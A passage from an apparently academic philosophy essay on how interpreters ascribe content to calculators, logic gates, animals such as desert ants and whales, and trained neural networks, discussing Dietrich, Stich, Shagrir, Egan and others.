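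A better reason is that different machines use different marks. One calculator may store its numbers in binary and another in decimal, so a rule about marks that holds for one will not hold for the other. Once the interpreter says what the marks stand for, a single statement that both calculators add covers them. McCarthy noticed the same thing about thermostats, which measure and represent temperature in many different ways but have much the same beliefs. Content therefore makes general laws about machines easier to state, although Stich thought it got in the way of general laws about people.

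The third premise needs the most further defence, because more than one interpretation may explain what a system does, and explanatory success may not show which one is correct.

The step from calculators to people depends on the sixth premise, which Dietrich acknowledges is an empirical hypothesis that may be false. He does not assume that human thinking consists of drawing rational inferences between propositions, and he allows that the functions might turn out to be operations on vectors (lists of numbers). His interpreter could therefore ascribe content to a subject whose reasoning did not follow her standards, which Davidson's interpreter could not do.

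Dietrich does not work through a human example, however, and it is less clear how his strategy would apply to one. Mrs. T, whom he does not discuss, still said that McKinley was assassinated after she had lost nearly every related belief. A psychologist explaining how she answered questions might say that she retrieved a stored sentence, and would need to ascribe only contents about words. A psychologist explaining how she drew conclusions about McKinley might need to ascribe contents about the man and his death. The ascriptions would still depend on context, as Stich said, but the context would be the capacity the psychologist had chosen to explain, which the psychologist could state in advance. It would not matter how much the psychologist and Mrs. T had in common.

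### Whether prior understanding is a resemblance

The fourth premise may conflict with Dietrich's requirement that the interpreter already understand the simpler functions. He grants that his desert tribe, which has no concept of addition, would explain a calculator differently from us, so it seems an interpreter must at least share some concepts with the system she interprets.

Dietrich's remarks about understanding make the objection more serious than it looks. He has no theory of understanding, but he suggests that understanding a function is partly knowing how to use, recognise and transform it. Someone who knows how to use addition can add. So when an engineer explains a calculator by saying that it adds, she and the calculator share a capacity. By Dietrich's own conditions, the same will be true of every simple function in every successful computational explanation.

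This is only a weak resemblance. The engineer must be able to carry out each step, perhaps slowly and with a pencil, but she need not otherwise think that way. A chess player who considers only a few moves herself can still follow a program's search through thousands of positions one step at a time. Following the steps doesn't require her to share the system's beliefs or standards of rationality, or to have a brain like it.

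She may also need fewer concepts than expected. Scott and Strachey point out that someone could use their rules without having heard of binary or decimal notation. She would need the concepts of number, zero, one, addition and multiplication, and the rest would follow from the rules.

Moreover, people can acquire concepts. The people in the desert could open the calculator and follow its smallest steps with pebbles, since each step involves little more than changing one mark according to others. They would not see at first that it was adding, but if they noticed that the marks for two heaps of pebbles always led to the mark for the combined heap, they could learn addition from the machine. An interpreter can do much less to acquire a similar brain or to give up her own beliefs about cucumbers and oxen. But Stich's anthropologist can also learn what the Nuer mean by their words, and to that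 extent she differs from the engineer only in degree.

Dietrich replies that every science depends on its theorists' goals and views of the world. If astronomers wanted to, they could still put the earth at the centre of the solar system and describe the planets' motion with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along larger circles. Nobody concludes from this that astronomy is unscientific. In *Computationalism* he makes the stronger claim that all explanations, including computational ones, are relative to what theorists understand and find satisfactory.

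The comparison with astronomy answers part of Stich's complaint about the Nuer and English psychologists. Two engineers with very different religions and temperaments will describe the same stack if both know arithmetic. If one lacks a concept, the other can teach it to her, and they can then test her description by pressing keys.

Dietrich's requirement of prior understanding does not settle whether a system can have content if it computes by steps nobody can understand. Astronomers who choose a different centre for the solar system are still describing the same planets, and the planets' positions do not depend on the choice. If Dietrich says the same about content, the system's states may represent things that no human interpreter can discover. If he says instead that states have only the contents that some theorist's explanation gives them, the system has no content until someone understands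 it. Only the first answer treats the requirement purely as a limit on interpreters.

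## Whether explanatory success settles which content a system has

According to Dietrich, an interpreter is justified in saying that a calculator is holding a 6 because the 6 explains what the calculator does next. But a second interpreter might explain the same behaviour equally well by ascribing different content. We would then need some criterion besides explanatory success to choose between the two ascriptions, and Stich could suspect that each interpreter is choosing the content that comes most naturally to someone like herself.

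### One adder and two kinds of number

An 8-bit adder takes in two strings of eight binary digits and puts out a third. If it receives 11111111 and 00000001, it puts out 00000000, because the sum needs a ninth digit and the adder has room for only eight. On the usual reading of binary numerals, the inputs stand for 255 and 1, so the answer should be 256 and the adder has made an overflow error.

Engineers use another reading when they need negative numbers. The leftmost digit counts for −128 instead of 128, and the other seven keep their usual values, so 11111111 stands for −128 + 127, which is −1. On this "signed" reading, the adder's output is correct, because −1 + 1 = 0. For the inputs 01111111 and 00000001, the output is 10000000, which is correct on the unsigned reading (127 + 1 = 128) but wrong on the signed reading, where it stands for −128.

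Both interpreters can explain the errors by the missing ninth digit. A third could say that the adder never makes errors, because it adds as a clock does and starts again from 0 after 255. All three predict every output correctly. The signed and unsigned readings also both fit Egan's definition of an adder in *How to Think about Mental Content*. She requires a mapping from physical states to numbers on which the states for *n* and *m* cause the state for *n* + *m*, and she allows some idealisation because no machine can cover the infinitely many cases of addition.

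Choosing the reading that makes the most answers correct is a much cruder rule than Davidson's charity, and it does not help. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the adder gets 49,152 right on the signed reading and only 32,896 on the unsigned one. An interpreter who followed this rule would have to prefer the signed reading even for an adder that counts cars entering a car park, where negative numbers make no sense. She would prefer the clock reading even more, and would have to say that the adder was right when the 256th car arrived and the display returned to 0.

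### A gate with three voltage ranges

The interpreters of the adder agree about which strings of digits go in and come out. The philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), describes a device for which even the inputs and outputs are in doubt.

Computers are made of logic gates, which turn input digits into an output digit. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Shagrir's device has two inputs and works with three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). It emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate, an interpreter must assign the three ranges to two digits, which means grouping medium with either low or high.

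| Input voltages | Output voltage | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If medium counts as 0, the device is an AND gate. If medium counts as 1, it is an OR gate.

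Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough standard, almost every physical system runs every program. Shagrir makes the much weaker claim that some devices compute more than one function. His groupings are not contrived, because each puts neighbouring voltages together and treats inputs and outputs alike, as engineers normally do when assigning digits to voltages.

He then adds a second gate, which emits a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. Suppose both gates receive the same two inputs. If an interpreter counts medium as 0, the device adds the inputs. The first gate gives the left digit of the sum and the second gives the right, so 1 and 1 produce 10, binary for 2. If the interpreter counts medium as 1, both gates are OR gates and the device does not add.

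A third gate emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if either is low, and a medium voltage otherwise. It is an AND gate whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, an interpreter using the first grouping says that the gate has turned two 0s into a 0, and one using the second says that it has turned two 1s into a 1. They agree about which function the gate computes but disagree about which values it has just processed.

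These devices are a problem for Dietrich's argument, which goes from the function a system computes to the contents of its states. Shagrir argues that one needs to know something about the contents to say which function the system is computing. (It is enough to know whether medium has the same content as low or as high. The digits could stand for numbers or for apples and oranges.) Dietrich does say that understanding a system and ascribing content to it happen together, so he could deny that either comes first. But then he cannot treat the function as independent evidence for the content.

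### Chess or war

Fodor's example of identical programs for a chess game and the Six Day War shows the limits of what an interpreter can learn from the computational strategy. Suppose a number in the machine's memory changes from 12 to 28. If the squares of a chessboard are numbered from 0, this change could represent a pawn moving from e2 to e4. It could also represent a tank division advancing from one sector of a map to another.

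The two interpreters agree about the number and every calculation that led to it. They disagree only about what the number stands for, and they have already explained each step the machine took before they reach that question. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, makes a similar point about Deep Junior, a real chess program. Its states represent positions on a chessboard because people have interpreted them that way, but people could have given them very different contents.

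Dietrich might reply that only the chess interpretation explains why the machine beats grandmasters. This is a good reply if the machine plays grandmasters, but then the interpreter relies on facts about the machine's opponents as well as its calculations.

### Coherence and its limits

Dietrich's own answer to underdetermination is that the whole interpretation must be coherent, as in Cummins's comparison with a cipher. This works well for real ciphers. Someone who intercepts three different symbols cannot tell whether they spell "cat" or "dog", but a page of them will usually have only one sensible reading. Real chess programs are also long, and they contain rules for castling and promoting pawns that would be very hard to interpret as part of a war, so the exact coincidence Fodor imagined is possible but extremely unlikely.

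The adder is different, because more evidence of the same kind never favours one reading. Engineers chose the signed code so that one circuit could handle both kinds of number. Combining more of Shagrir's gates does not make them less ambiguous either. He cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the two groupings are very unlikely to lead to the same overall function in a device with five or more such gates.

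Codebreakers also know that the message is in some human language and was meant to be understood, and they have a fair idea of what people write to each other about. An interpreter without this background has to decide what counts as coherent. She may think it more sensible for two gates to add than to give the same answer twice. But someone who designs aircraft controls, where duplicate circuits guard against failure, may find two OR gates sensible. Here an interpreter's outlook can influence the choice, though the relevant difference is in experience, not mental machinery.

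### What the device is connected to

An engineer who wants to know whether Shagrir's gate is computing AND or OR can look at what its output does. If the gate is wired to a lamp that lights only above 6 volts, a medium output has the same effect as a low one, and she has a reason to group them. If the lamp lights at 4 volts, she has a reason to group medium with high.

Similarly, an ordinary computer uses the same circuit to add signed and unsigned numbers, and the processor records a separate warning for each kind of overflow. A program that checks the signed warning before its next step is using the bit strings as signed numbers. The engineer can learn this from the program, regardless of which reading she prefers.

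According to *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic theory of computation, holds that a device's components, their functions and their organisation determine how its voltages should be grouped. He is less concerned about interpreters who agree on the grouping but swap the labels 0 and 1. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* quotes his view that relabelling depends purely on the observer and does not change how the system works.

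Swapping the labels also turns AND into OR, however, and Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives a case where this seems to matter. A robot arm has a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface, and a single gate connects the sensors to the arm. The gate's output is low if both inputs are low and high otherwise. In one robot, high voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves if either side touches something. In another, low voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves only if both sides touch something. The gate is physically the same in both, but it is natural to explain the first arm's movements by OR and the second's by AND. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

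Egan disagrees in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She accepts that facts outside the gate make the difference, but says they are ordinary causal facts about which voltages reach it and what follows. She thinks that once someone has described how the gate responds to each voltage, nothing is left for content to settle.

Neither Egan's view nor Shagrir's requires the engineer to resemble a robot arm. If Egan is right, she can identify the computation without first ascribing content, which would help Dietrich avoid the circle. If Shagrir is right, she needs to know what the voltages represent, but she can still learn a lot by tracing the wires.

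But the engineer cannot tell from the wires whether a high voltage represents pressure, an object touching the arm, or only a bent spring inside the sensor, since all three normally occur together. Shagrir adds that one can extend the ambiguity of a gate to a whole system, in which case the engineer has to look beyond the robot.

### What the interpreter wants to explain

Egan proposes that interpreters ascribe two kinds of content for different reasons. She illustrates this with David Marr's theory of early vision, in which one part of the visual system slightly blurs the pattern of light on the retina and then calculates how sharply the brightness changes from place to place. The inputs and outputs of this mechanism represent numbers, and Egan calls this their mathematical content. The same mechanism could be in an ear and do the same calculation on sound, so its mathematical content does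 not depend on where it is.

Scientists also say that the mechanism helps to represent the edges of objects. Egan calls this cognitive content and regards it as a "gloss" that connects the mathematics with what the scientists set out to explain, which is how animals see their surroundings. If poor light leads the mechanism to respond to a shadow, scientists say that it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. It has failed at the task of seeing, although its calculation is the same as ever.

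Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate's states vary with shadows instead, which helps its owner see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This is accurate, but readers on Earth dislike the new word and the appendices needed to understand it, and sales fall. The author's choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on who is reading and what they want to know.

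This is a realistic account of how scientists write, and it explains why two of them can ascribe different contents to one structure without either being wrong. They cannot ascribe just any content, since Egan requires that the system use the structure in a way that helps with the task. But it is odd that what an animal's visual states represent should depend partly on what readers find convenient, when the animal would see just as well if nobody had written about its vision. Egan would accept this, because she does not think that cognitive scientists are trying to find the one true content of a mental state.

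In her story, readers on Earth prefer "edge" because they live among objects whose edges matter to them. A blind scientist on Earth would have the same reason to use the word, but a sighted scientist from the other planet would not, so the purposes in the story do not come from resemblance in any strong sense.

The adder example suggests that interpreters' purposes also affect mathematical content, which Egan treats as part of the theory itself. The adder alone does not determine whether a string stands for 255 or −1, which is a question of mathematical content. Egan does concede that mathematical content has a practical rationale, because theorists choose from a toolbox of functions they already understand. Dietrich's requirement that the interpreter understand the simpler functions has much the same effect.

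### Causes and biological functions

Other philosophers have tried to explain content without an interpreter. Fred Dretske started from the way natural signs carry information, as smoke does about fire. Ruth Millikan appealed to evolution, and in particular to what a state did that helped an animal's ancestors survive. If either kind of theory is right, a state has its content whether or not anyone ascribes it. An interpreter's resemblance to the system could then make the content easier or harder to discover, but it could not affect what the content is.

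A simple causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, implies that a state can never misrepresent. A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies and also at small pellets. If both cause the same state in the frog, the theory implies that the state represents "fly or pellet", so the frog is right every time. Dretske thought that a state with real content must be able to misrepresent, so he needed to say which of its causes the state represents.

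A biologist can use evolutionary history to determine what the frog's state represents. Flies, not pellets, nourished the frog's ancestors, so she can say that the state's function is to detect flies and that the frog has mistaken the pellet for one. She can learn this from the frog's diet and descent. Having a visual system like the frog's would not help her learn it, and might mislead her if it made flies and pellets look the same.

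Egan objects that the history does not single out one content. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were also food and small dark moving things. A theorist who looks at what the frog needed will favour food, and one who looks at what its eyes could detect will favour small dark moving things. On the second answer, the frog was right about the pellet after all. Stich made a similar complaint about Dennett's appeal to rationality. Adding the history of the frog's ancestors rules out some candidates but still leaves more than one.

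Causal and evolutionary theories also have difficulty with numbers. Fires cause smoke, but the number 7 does not cause anything, and no animal's ancestors ever interacted with it. Egan thinks these theories therefore have no chance of explaining mathematical content. Someone can still say that a calculator's states represent numbers because its designers built it for arithmetic, but this relies on the designers' intentions. The theories work best for animal perception, while Dietrich's best examples are calculators and computers.

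### Dietrich's duplicate

Dietrich rejects causal history as a guide to content. He imagines that somebody made an exact duplicate of him yesterday. Only the original has any family connection with his dead great-grandmother, and Stich would say only the original can think about her. Dietrich says both can, because he and his duplicate compute the same function, so the contents that explain what one does also explain what the other does. This lets him keep content in psychology while respecting Stich's autonomy principle, which restricts psychologists to what duplicates share.

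In a note, Dietrich concedes that a causal theorist might agree with him about this case. The duplicate is a copy of someone who had the right connection, and that may be enough to link it to her. People on Earth and their doubles on Twin Earth have no such link, because they came about independently.

Suppose Dietrich and his double each believe of their own great-grandmother that she emigrated at nineteen. The woman on Earth did, but the woman on Twin Earth was twenty and always said she had been nineteen, so the two men have heard the same story. One man's belief is true and the other's is false. If both beliefs were about the same woman and had the same content, they would both be true or both be false.

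An interpreter on Earth who followed Dietrich might say that both men are thinking about the woman on Earth, which would make both beliefs true. An interpreter on Twin Earth could say with equal justification that both are thinking about the woman there, which would make both beliefs false. The function the men compute gives no reason to prefer either answer. The interpreters would be choosing by where they live, and Dietrich introduced his strategy to keep accidents of that kind out of psychology.

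He could instead say that the two men share only a general content, such as that a certain great-grandmother emigrated at nineteen, and that their surroundings determine which woman makes it true. This view is consistent and resembles Fodor's narrow content, but an interpreter could then describe everything the men share without mentioning anyone in particular. She could say that each man misses a woman of a certain description, but not which woman he misses.

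Dietrich's premise that duplicates compute the same function is also open to doubt. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir discusses two imaginary mechanisms from the philosopher Martin Davies. "Visex" uses the difference between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are. "Audex" is physically identical but belongs to a remote species, in which it works out some property of sounds. Shagrir says the mechanisms compute different functions if the two tasks depend on different groupings of the same physical states. Since Dietrich himself thinks that identifying a function takes interpretation, he cannot assume that two systems compute the same function just because they are physically alike.

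Dietrich would do better to give up the claim about duplicates. He says that the causal connections behind reference are not useful for explaining cognition. That is plausible if an interpreter wants to know how the man remembers a name, but not if she wants to know why he left flowers on one grave and not another. Stich's principle faced the same problem with the letter to Eisenhower. Dietrich's own rule, to ascribe whatever explains what the system does, supports mentioning the woman in the grave. If he followed that rule, he would have to give up the autonomy principle but could keep the rest of the computational strategy.

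### How much choice remains

What an interpreter should ascribe depends partly on what she chooses to explain. Someone studying the adder as circuitry may need to ascribe only strings of digits to it, while someone repairing a car park's display has to say that the adder has lost count of the cars. Their ascriptions differ because they are explaining different things, and each can accept the other's.

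Once the interpreter has chosen a question, far fewer ascriptions of content usually fit the facts than fit the device considered alone. She can trace where the output goes, read the rest of the program, and ask the people who built or use the machine. People who share the designers' language and interests can get some of this evidence more easily, but others can learn it too.

Sometimes all the facts about a system leave more than one reading open. If an adder circuit was designed for both signed and unsigned numbers and no program is using it, an interpreter who insists on one reading has not discovered anything about the circuit. Similarly, an interpreter may learn everything about a frog's eyes, diet and ancestors and still be left with both "food" and "small dark moving thing" as possible contents. She may then pick whichever seems more natural to her, and Stich would be right that her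 choice reflects her own outlook. But an interpreter who chose the other description would expect the frog to flick its tongue at the same moment. The two would disagree only about whether a frog that caught a pellet had made a mistake.

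## What the study of animals unlike us shows

A desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* weighs about a hundredth of a gram, and its brain weighs about a tenth of a milligram. It steers partly by the polarisation of skylight, which people can hardly see. An interpreter who had to compare an animal with herself to say what its states represent should do badly with this ant. Yet biologists say that it keeps a record of the distance and direction to its nest, and they have tested this by experiment.

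### How an ant finds its way home

The ants forage alone and can wander as far as 1,200 metres on a single trip, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. After finding food, an ant returns by a direct route, even across a salt pan with no landmarks. Biologists explain this by path integration, in which the ant keeps a running total of the distance and direction of each stretch of its journey.

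If the stretches have lengths d₁, d₂, … and directions θ₁, θ₂, …, the ant's position relative to the nest is x = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ and y = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ. The distance home is √(x² + y²), and the direction home is opposite to the direction from the nest to the ant. An ant that walks 8 metres east and then 6 metres north has walked 14 metres but is only 10 metres from home. It needs to remember only the running total (x, y), not the separate stretches. Biologists call this total the home vector.

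Biologists test the hypothesis by catching an ant that is about to carry food home and releasing it somewhere else. The ant walks in the direction, and for roughly the distance, that would have taken it home from where they caught it, and then begins to search in loops. Since this path does not lead to the nest, the ant cannot be following the nest's sight or smell. From the place where it starts to search, biologists can also measure, in metres, the nest's position according to the ant's home vector.

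### Stilts and stumps

An ant has to measure distances to add them up. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested whether it measures them by its strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they caught the ants and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs short. They then released the ants in a parallel, much longer channel and noted where they searched for the nest. They tested the same ants again after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs.

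| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered for both journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthened with stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut off at mid-shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants that walked out on normal legs and back on stilts went about 5 metres too far, and those that walked back on shortened legs stopped 3 to 4 metres short. When their legs were the same length in both directions, the ants searched in about the right place. The distances are medians for 25 ants in each group.

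An interpreter who imagined herself in the ant's position could have wrongly expected stilts to shorten its strides, because a person on stilts takes short, careful steps. The researchers were aware of this risk, so they filmed the ants and found that those on stilts did take longer strides. The longer strides alone should have carried them about 31% too far, but they went 50% too far. Ants with shortened legs also fell further short than their shorter strides would explain. Stride length therefore explains the direction of the errors and much, but not all, of their size.

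These results rule out some contents for the home vector. Ants on stilts often walked more slowly than normal ants, so they should have stopped short if they measured distance by time. The home vector also does not seem to record effort, because earlier experiments had shown that ants carrying heavy loads still judge distance well.

Whether the ant's record represents distance or number of strides is harder to decide. An ant on stilts that walks too far has misjudged its distance from home if the record represents distance, but has made little or no mistake if it represents strides. Other experiments favour distance. An ant that crosses hills walks further than the level distance to its nest, but *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that its path integration remains accurate. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the ant takes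 account of both the number of its strides and their length, which varies with speed and load. Because the record continues to match level distance when terrain, speed and load change, it is better described as a record of distance.

None of this shows whether the record represents the nest or only the place the ant set out from. Normally these are the same place, so both descriptions predict the same walk home.

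### How biologists justify what they ascribe

Kelle Dhein, a philosopher of science, studied how this research group came to ascribe content to ants. According to *The Meaning of Meaning in Insect Navigation Research* (Dhein 2021), the researchers do so when a process in the animal's nervous system reliably achieves a difficult goal. They judge reliability by comparing what many ants do in different conditions, and they accept that a few ants will behave oddly.

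This is close to Dietrich's computational strategy. The researchers interpret the ant as computing its way home, divide that computation into measuring directions, measuring distances and adding them, and then look for the parts of the ant that do each job. Their first ascription of content led to their next experiment, because an ant that adds up distances must have some way to measure them.

The researchers also need to know the ant's goal, and Dhein finds that they rely on assumptions about evolution to identify it. Rüdiger Wehner, who founded the research programme, advises his colleagues to ask the questions that the ant had to answer during its evolutionary history, rather than those that occur to a human investigator. People readily understand wanting to get home, which may have helped somebody think of the hypothesis, but the evidence for it is where the ants turned round.

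The method does not always produce agreement. Biologists have argued for decades over whether insects have cognitive maps, which would represent how places lie in relation to one another and so let an animal take a new shortcut between them. Dhein traces the dispute to research groups that learned different standards for justifying claims about content. If he is right, an interpreter's background does affect what content she ascribes, but the difference comes from her scientific training, since all the researchers are equally unlike an insect.

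### Burge and the charge that content is idle

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that the science of perception already ascribes content to many animals without requiring them to have concepts. The perceptual states he has in mind can be accurate or inaccurate, but they are more basic than the beliefs that Davidson denied to creatures without language.

His argument relies on perceptual constancies, such as seeing an object's size correctly from different distances. A post 1 metre tall at a distance of 5 metres casts an image of the same size on the eye as a post 2 metres tall at 10 metres. An animal that sees sizes correctly as it moves about must therefore separate size from distance, which the image alone does not do. Psychologists explain this ability by saying that the animal's visual system represents the object's size, sometimes wrongly. They can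 test whether a species has the ability regardless of how much it resembles them.

Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, deny that constancies show this much. In one of their examples, people judge the distance of near objects by how far their eyes turn inwards. Burge counts this as a clear case of perception. But the distance follows from the angles of the eyes by simple geometry, so the visual system has no missing information to supply.

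Ganson and colleagues also object that a state can have a meaning that explains nothing. Some bacteria swim towards places of a suitable temperature, and one can say that a state of the bacterium represents warmth. If the surroundings changed so that this state no longer went with warmth, the bacterium would still respond to it as before. But a rat that has learned to find food behind white walls would stop going to them if the food were no longer there. They think that meaning helps explain the rat's behaviour but not the bacterium's, and that an animal could have constancies and still be like the bacterium.

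The stilts experiment is close to the change they imagine. After the operation, each stride covered more ground, but the ants responded to their strides in much the same way as before. This may count against content in the ant, but a rat would not give up on white walls after one disappointment either. The later trips do not show that the ants learned anything about their new legs, because an ant that walks out and back on the same legs will get home without learning.

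Dietrich would have a different reason to keep the content. Honeybees measure distance mainly by how the scene moves past their eyes. Desert ants rely mostly on strides, though *Two distance memories in desert ants* reports that they also use visual motion. A biologist who described only strides and moving images would have separate accounts of the two species, and would miss that both measure distance in order to get home. The same reason applies to ascribing numbers to two calculators that use different marks. Biologists therefore have a use for the content, even if, as Ganson and colleagues would say, it makes no difference to what the individual ant does.

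Burge's own position is hard to apply to some animals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a spider that often loses sight of its prey while approaching it. It seems natural to say that the spider still represents where the prey is when the prey is out of sight. Burge has to call this perception, because he attributes no other kind of representation to the spider. A biologist who ascribes whatever explains the spider's route does not have this problem.

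### What our sentences leave out

Some philosophers who are confident that animals think still doubt that we can say what they think. Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, considers four explanations. The first three are that scientists may not have had enough time, that animals cannot tell us, and that their thoughts may be about things unfamiliar to us. He prefers the fourth, that animals do not think in anything like sentences.

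Beck (2019) compares describing an animal's thought to describing the *Mona Lisa*. One can say that the painting shows a woman with a faint smile, but no sentence captures it exactly. He does not mean that animals think in pictures. His example is Sarah, a chimpanzee who laboriously learned a rudimentary language but never mastered the kind of grammar that a three-year-old picks up without effort.

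Suppose a pigeon can tell 40 pecks from 50 but not from 42, and that some quantity in its brain grows with the number of pecks. The description "the pigeon thinks it has pecked 40 times" is too precise, because 40 is by definition one less than 41, and the pigeon does not distinguish the two. "About 40 times" is better, but it leaves out how the pigeon's uncertainty is distributed.

Beck's explanation is that we lack the words to express the animal's thought, which assumes that the animal has a thought with content. Stich instead blamed the everyday concept of belief for the difficulty of saying what Fido believes.

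A scientist can also ascribe content without using sentences. In the leg experiment, the graph of where normal ants searched was 6 metres wide at half its height, which gives a better idea of how precise their record was than any "that" clause could. Beck could reply that a graph describes the ant's state without expressing what the ant thinks. If ascribing content means finding a sentence the interpreter could use to express the same thought, then she does need a mind that works in a similar format. But she would also have trouble putting her own experience of the *Mona Lisa* into a sentence, so a difference in format need not be a difference between species.

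### Morgan's canon and the opposite mistake

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, still taught as Morgan's canon, that an interpreter should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn this by accident, after putting his head through the railings many times, but a visitor who had not seen that might have thought the dog understood latches.

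The rule is meant to keep interpreters from being misled by resemblance. A person who opens a gate usually knows how it works, so she is inclined to credit the dog with the same knowledge. Morgan still thought psychologists could interpret animals only by starting from their own minds, so he wanted a rule to restrain them. Comparative psychologists have kept this restraint. Waldberg (2023), in *Can We Understand Nonhuman Minds Without Folk Psychology?*, describes a ban on explaining animal behaviour with everyday psychological concepts as one of the field's central commitments.

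The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", a refusal to see humanlike features in animals that have them. A young chimpanzee makes a panting noise when tickled and comes back for more, but a cautious observer may decline to call this laughter. De Waal replied that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that the same process produces the behavior in both than that each evolved its own.

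De Waal's argument supports using resemblance as evidence. Chimpanzees and people have a recent common ancestor, so what is true of one is a reasonable first guess about the other. The guess can be wrong, but a biologist can test it. A biologist studying ants has no such guess. People learn to add vectors in school, while ants do it with a brain that weighs a tenth of a milligram, so it is unclear whether adding vectors is a high faculty or a low one. Morgan's canon is therefore not much help either.

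### Translating without a dictionary

Project CETI, a research group that studies sperm whales, hopes to translate their calls into English, though no dictionary of the calls exists. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when recordings of the calls alone would be enough to translate them.

They illustrate the idea with an example in Welsh. A reader who knows no Welsh sees three sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and is told that they resemble some English sentences about which sea creatures eat which. "Bwytaodd" appears every time, so it probably means "eat". In the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is probably "shark". "Eog" must then be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". The reader has used only the pattern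 of the words and some facts about fish.

In the general theory, a computer considers many possible translators, each of which turns every call into an English text. A language model estimates how plausible each text is, and the computer chooses the translator whose texts are most plausible overall. A wrong translator will eventually produce nonsense. Suppose a random tenth of all texts are nonsense and a translator gets 100 different calls wrong. The chance that none of those 100 translations is nonsense is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

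Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like these, the share of calls that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)).

Here |Θ| is the number of possible translators, α is the share of texts that are nonsense, m is the number of recorded calls, and |T| measures how many different messages the whales can send. More recordings reduce the error, but only up to a limit set by |T|. If the whales can send only a few different messages, too many wrong translations will remain plausible.

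Guaranteeing an accurate translation can require a great many calls. If half of all texts are nonsense, a thousand binary digits are enough to specify a translator, and the whales have at least 16 million possible messages, then a million calls guarantee an error below 1%. A translation network with 5 billion adjustable numbers would need tens of trillions of calls for the same guarantee, though it might do well with far fewer.

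Recent work on whales mainly concerns how rich their communication is. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues reported that sperm whales vary the rhythm and tempo of their clicks in systematic combinations, and in 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues described patterns in the clicks that resemble vowels. Neither result establishes what any call means.

The theory also assumes that a correct translation exists, that it is among the candidates, and that the language model never treats it as impossible. The last assumption is a form of charity. Davidson's interpreter supposes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly coherent, and the theory supposes that whales say things an English reader would find believable. This assumption is meant to be weak. The paper does not assume that whales talk about smartphones, and it suggests describing the whales to the language model first, so that the model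 judges plausibility with their lives in mind.

Much of what the computer needs is therefore knowledge about whales and the sea. In one of the paper's examples, a translator wrongly turns "reef" into "ocean basin". The error shows when the translation goes on to mention sea turtles there, because turtles do not live in the deep ocean. An interpreter can know this without being at all like a whale. But a language model learns what is plausible from things that people chose to write, and whales may care about matters that nobody has written about. According to the paper, a conversation about echolocation might come out only as "(something about echolocation)".

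In the theorem, common ground (α) is a matter of degree. As α gets smaller, the translator needs more data and a richer language to reach the same accuracy, but translation becomes impossible only when α reaches zero. This differs from Davidson's view that a creature too unlike its interpreter would have no thoughts to interpret.

Goldwasser and colleagues also worry that a person and a whale might converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. The computer in their theory could not detect the fault, because it has only the calls. A biologist on a boat can check the translator against the whales' behavior. If it renders a call as "dive", she can play the call and see whether the whales go down.

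## Reading content in trained neural networks

Nobody designs the steps of a trained neural network, so an engineer interpreting one cannot assume a design behind them, as she could with a calculator whose design she had never seen. A network is a long series of simple calculations on lists of numbers. Its makers choose the general form of the calculations and a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A training program then gradually adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the network does the task well. Afterwards its makers can look up every weight and every intermediate number, but they cannot tell at a glance what any of them represents.

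Trained networks are therefore a harder test of Dietrich's computational strategy than his calculator is. They are still only a partial test, because researchers usually know what function they trained a network to perform and have to discover the steps it uses.

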